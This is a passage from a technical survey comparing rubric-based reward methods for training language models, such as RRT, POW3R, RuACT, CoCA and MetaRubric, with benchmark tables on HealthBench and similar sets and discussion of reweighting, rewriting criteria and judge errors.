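RRT beat the weighted sum by 1.7 points. On the medical and science sets, the researchers divided the criteria into eight bands by how often the untrained model failed them. RRT led by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the bands, including all the harder ones. Its responses were shorter than the weighted sum's, so it didn't gain points by adding text. When the researchers estimated difficulty from pass rates instead of with the network, and gave every criterion the same discrimination, the gain almost disappeared.

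The evidence that RRT has a general advantage over the weighted sum is weak. Each condition had only one training run, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between runs. With two other models, the share of criteria met was 0.2 points lower under RRT than under the weighted sum in one case and 0.1 points higher in the other. Qwen3.5-4B policies trained with RRT gained only 0.1 to 0.7 points on HealthBench and ResearchQA.

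RRT can also reduce the cost of judging. The information that a verdict gives about a response of quality z is

I = a²φ(u)² / (P(1 − P)), with u = a(z − b)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a response of quality 1, this comes to 2.55 for the dose, 0.13 for the formula and 0.06 for the tone, so the judge should check the dose first. After each verdict, the program updates its quality estimates for the group and chooses the next criterion.

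With half of the criteria judged in this way, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with every criterion judged, and each training step took about a quarter less time. Choosing half of the criteria at random lowered the weighted sum's average score by 2.3 points. Judging only half of the criteria in this way therefore saves time, but it loses nearly all of RRT's own gain.

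The method assumes that every criterion tracks the same quality, so better responses are more likely to pass each one. It also assumes that, for responses of equal quality, passing one criterion doesn't make passing another more likely. In tests by Yazdani and colleagues, the estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and most of the rest came from criteria with similar wording. But some rubrics contain trade-offs. For example, a walking tour with more history at each stop is less likely to stay under 300 words, so a single quality score can't describe how well it does on both.

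### Shifting weight towards contrast

POW3R is more conservative than RRT because it starts from the human weights. It measures a criterion's contrast by the standard deviation of its verdicts, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that pass. It divides this by the average for the same category, such as accuracy or completeness, and takes the midpoint between the result and 1. The final factor, which multiplies the human weight, must lie between 0.67 and 1.5. If a category has two equally weighted criteria, one that half the responses pass and one that all pass, the factors move towards 1.48 and 0.67.

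This cannot make the second criterion affect the ranking, because that criterion cancels out at any weight. But each category has a fixed share of the reward, so weight taken from an inactive criterion goes to the active ones in the same category. A category with many inactive criteria therefore keeps more influence over the ranking.

Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with a plain weighted sum and with a version that balances the categories but keeps the weights within each category unchanged. They trained three models on each of two datasets and averaged three runs per setting. The HealthBench scores come from its hard subset.

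| Model and dataset | Untrained | Weighted sum | Balanced categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma3-4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma3-4B, images | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |

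Balancing the categories added 1.0 point on average, and adjusting the weights within them added another 1.2. Others also found small gains. POW3R beat the weighted sum by 0.9 points in the experiment by Yazdani and colleagues, and a similar reweighting method in *RuACT* gained 0.8 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.2 with a smaller one.

Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R needs 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps, but reweighting may not explain all of it. Every factor stays at 1 for the first epoch, normally a full pass through the training prompts, so during that epoch POW3R is identical to balanced categories. POW3R was already well ahead at the first checkpoint, after 83 steps. Reweighting can explain that early lead only if the first epoch had ended by then.

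### Reviving inactive criteria

Reweighting can't introduce behaviour that none of the sampled responses contains, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*. *RuACT* therefore treats the two kinds of inactive criteria differently. For unreachable criteria, it relies on the fact that the policy can often do what a criterion requires but rarely does so unprompted. On 100 such criteria, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the pass rate from 1.1% to 91.3%, while generic advice raised it only to 3.4%.

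The method gives up to three unreachable criteria to a frozen copy of the policy, which acts as a teacher. The policy learns to match the teacher's word probabilities without seeing the criteria. The method uses the teacher only if a response written with the criteria scores higher on the whole rubric than every ordinary response, which was true for 45% of the prompts. Removing that condition lowered the HealthBench score of a policy trained with the teacher alone from 38.6% to 37.5%, so some of the guidance evidently improved responses on the targeted criteria but made them worse on others.

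Saturated criteria need finer distinctions instead. A model splits each one into narrower child criteria, and the system keeps up to three that separate the current responses. The children share half of the parent's weight, so the overall requirement counts no more than before. Most of the proposed children failed because all eight responses received the same verdict on 64% of them.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical and scientific prompts and averaged its scores over four benchmarks.

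| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.8 |
| Weighted sum | 56.5 |
| Reweighting | 57.3 |
| Child criteria only | 57.3 |
| Teacher only | 57.6 |
| Both (*RuACT*) | 59.1 |

Combining the two parts worked better than using either one alone with this model, but with the 1.7-billion-parameter model the combination scored only 0.2 points higher than the child criteria alone. Ordinary training also makes some unreachable criteria reachable. By step 200, the policy trained on the weighted sum could meet 35% of the initially unreachable criteria at least once in eight attempts, compared with 43% for *RuACT*.

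### Rewriting criteria as the policy improves

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the difficulty of the criteria. Its method, CoCA, samples four responses with the rubric in the prompt and four without it. A model makes a criterion stricter if all eight responses pass it, and relaxes it to count partial progress if all eight fail. The rewritten criterion keeps its weight and is meant to keep its original purpose. CoCA also trains the policy on what it can do with the rubric in the prompt, much as *RuACT* does. Its ablation used Qwen3-8B and two medical benchmarks.

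| Version | HealthBench-Hard | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Rewritten criteria only | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Everything except rewriting | 43.1 | 51.0 |
| Full CoCA | 46.9 | 52.8 |

Rewriting alone accounted for most of the gain on HealthBench-Hard but lowered the score on LLMEval-Med. The training prompts came from the rest of HealthBench, so the rewritten criteria may have helped mainly on rubrics similar to the originals.

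*MetaRubric* also changes both wording and weights, but to prevent false credit. It deleted the required content from responses that had passed, and GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time. It therefore makes loose wording more exact. For example, "considers the patient's location" would become "asks for the patient's location", so that a response that only mentions regional differences would no longer pass. A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with a panel of stronger judges on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

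*MetaRubric* groups criteria by severity and by how they depend on the facts of the case. It then raises the weight of groups that the policy fails more often than average and lowers the weight of the others. Unlike in POW3R, a criterion that every response fails gains weight, even though it can't yet influence the ranking of responses.

With Qwen3-4B, freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the score from 13.0 to 9.9 on HealthBench-Hard's accuracy criteria and from 26.4 to 22.0 on a dental X-ray benchmark. Ordinary training scored higher on both (10.6 and 23.2), so the method's other parts didn't help by themselves.

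A new policy trained from the start on the final rubric scored 9.0 and 21.8. Its gains over the untrained model were only 5% and 21% of the full method's, and it did worse than a policy trained in the ordinary way on the original criteria. The final rubric evidently suited a policy that had already learned from the earlier versions, rather than being better in general, although each result comes from a single run.

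### Adding criteria from the policy's own responses

A rubric may also lack the criterion that would separate two responses. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two responses get full marks, although one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. The paper's method, OnlineRubrics, compares pairs of responses during training and derives new criteria from their differences, including errors the original rubric didn't mention.

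Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared OnlineRubrics, which adds new criteria, with training on fixed rubrics. Averaged over seven benchmarks, OnlineRubrics scored 0.1 points higher with Qwen3-4B, 1.4 with Qwen3-8B and 1.3 with Gemma-3-4B. CoCA, which rewrites old criteria, scored 2.5, 2.4 and 3.1 points higher than fixed rubrics. But CoCA also teaches the policy with the rubric in view, so the comparison doesn't show whether rewriting old criteria works better than adding new ones.

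*DR Tulu* likewise updates its criteria while the policy trains. According to Huang and colleagues, it draws them from contrasts between responses and from new evidence the policy finds in its searches. This suits research tasks, where whoever writes a fixed rubric can't know which documents the policy will find.

### Separating excellent responses from good ones

*Chasing the Tail* gives a mathematical reason to focus on the best responses. Under a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. Then 63% of the ideal policy's responses come from the original model's top tenth, and fewer than 1% come from its bottom half. Ranking mistakes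 therefore hardly matter among poor responses but affect most of what the policy writes when they occur near the top.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how different ranking errors in a reward would affect the result of training. Training with a reward that correctly ranks only the top 10% of responses soon comes close to the best possible result as the policy moves away from the original model. A reward that reverses the order at the top can look acceptable early in training and fail later.

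Their method, described earlier, writes new criteria by comparing pairs of strong responses. In one medical example, two responses tied until the model added a criterion that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one response met it. The table shows how often the rubrics picked the response that GPT-4.1 preferred. The stronger pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the weaker ones from its base model. Ties count as errors, so random guessing wouldn't necessarily score 50%.

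| Rubric | Stronger pairs | Weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair of good responses added | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair of excellent responses added | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs of excellent responses | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from a varied set of models | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Comparing excellent responses helped mostly with the stronger pairs, as the theory suggests. But the rubrics from varied pairs were slightly less accurate on the stronger pairs than the other four-pair rubrics, and still led to a better policy on HealthBench (0.351 against 0.335). In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained on the rubrics from varied pairs held their gains until late in training.

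GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the preferences, so the accuracy figures may overstate the benefit. HealthBench's physician-written criteria provide a more independent check.

These findings are compatible with those on unreachable criteria. A small policy may fail every criterion that separates two excellent responses, but such a criterion can become informative later, once the policy reliably meets the easier ones. A fixed rubric with a wide range of difficulty may therefore get some of the benefit of rewriting the rubric.

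### When informative criteria point the wrong way

All these methods change what the policy is rewarded for, so they can move training away from what experts considered important. In POW3R's image dataset, people gave criteria weights from 1 to 5. POW3R multiplies these weights by factors between 0.67 and 1.5, so a criterion of weight 3 can count as 4.5 while one of weight 5 counts as 3.35. *MetaRubric* prevents such reversals between comparable criteria by requiring that a must-have always weigh more than a nice-to-have. RRT doesn't use the human weights in its reward. A rare but vital warning that has little connection with the other criteria would get a low discrimination, and so little influence, even if physicians had given it 10 points.

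Rewriting criteria carries a different risk. If all responses to the bicarbonate question omit the dose, CoCA might relax the criterion to "recommends starting below the calculated amount". This gives the policy an easier first step to learn, but the relaxed criterion keeps the full weight of the original must-have. Unless the system later tightens it, training provides no incentive to state the dose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also warn that new criteria may separate responses by superficial features such as length or format.

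Contrast can also come from the judge's errors. If the judge guesses at random on a criterion, the pass rate is near 50%, which gives the highest possible variance, so POW3R would increase that criterion's weight. RRT should give such a criterion a low discrimination, and in simulations it performed better than an unweighted average when errors affected only some criteria. It did slightly worse when the judge was more lenient towards longer responses, because that error affects many criteria in the same direction and looks like a difference in quality.

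*RuACT* directly tests whether more contrast means a better reward. An independent judge rated responses to 300 prompts, and the paper measures how often different versions of the reward distinguished two responses and how often they agreed with the judge about which was better. A tie in the reward counted as half an agreement.

| Criteria in the reward | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the judge |
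|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matching child criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled child criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled criteria produced the widest spread of rewards but the worst agreement, so a developer who looked only at the spread would have chosen them. Tyagi et al. and Yazdani et al. avoid this mistake by changing the reward only during training and scoring the finished policies with the original criteria and weights.
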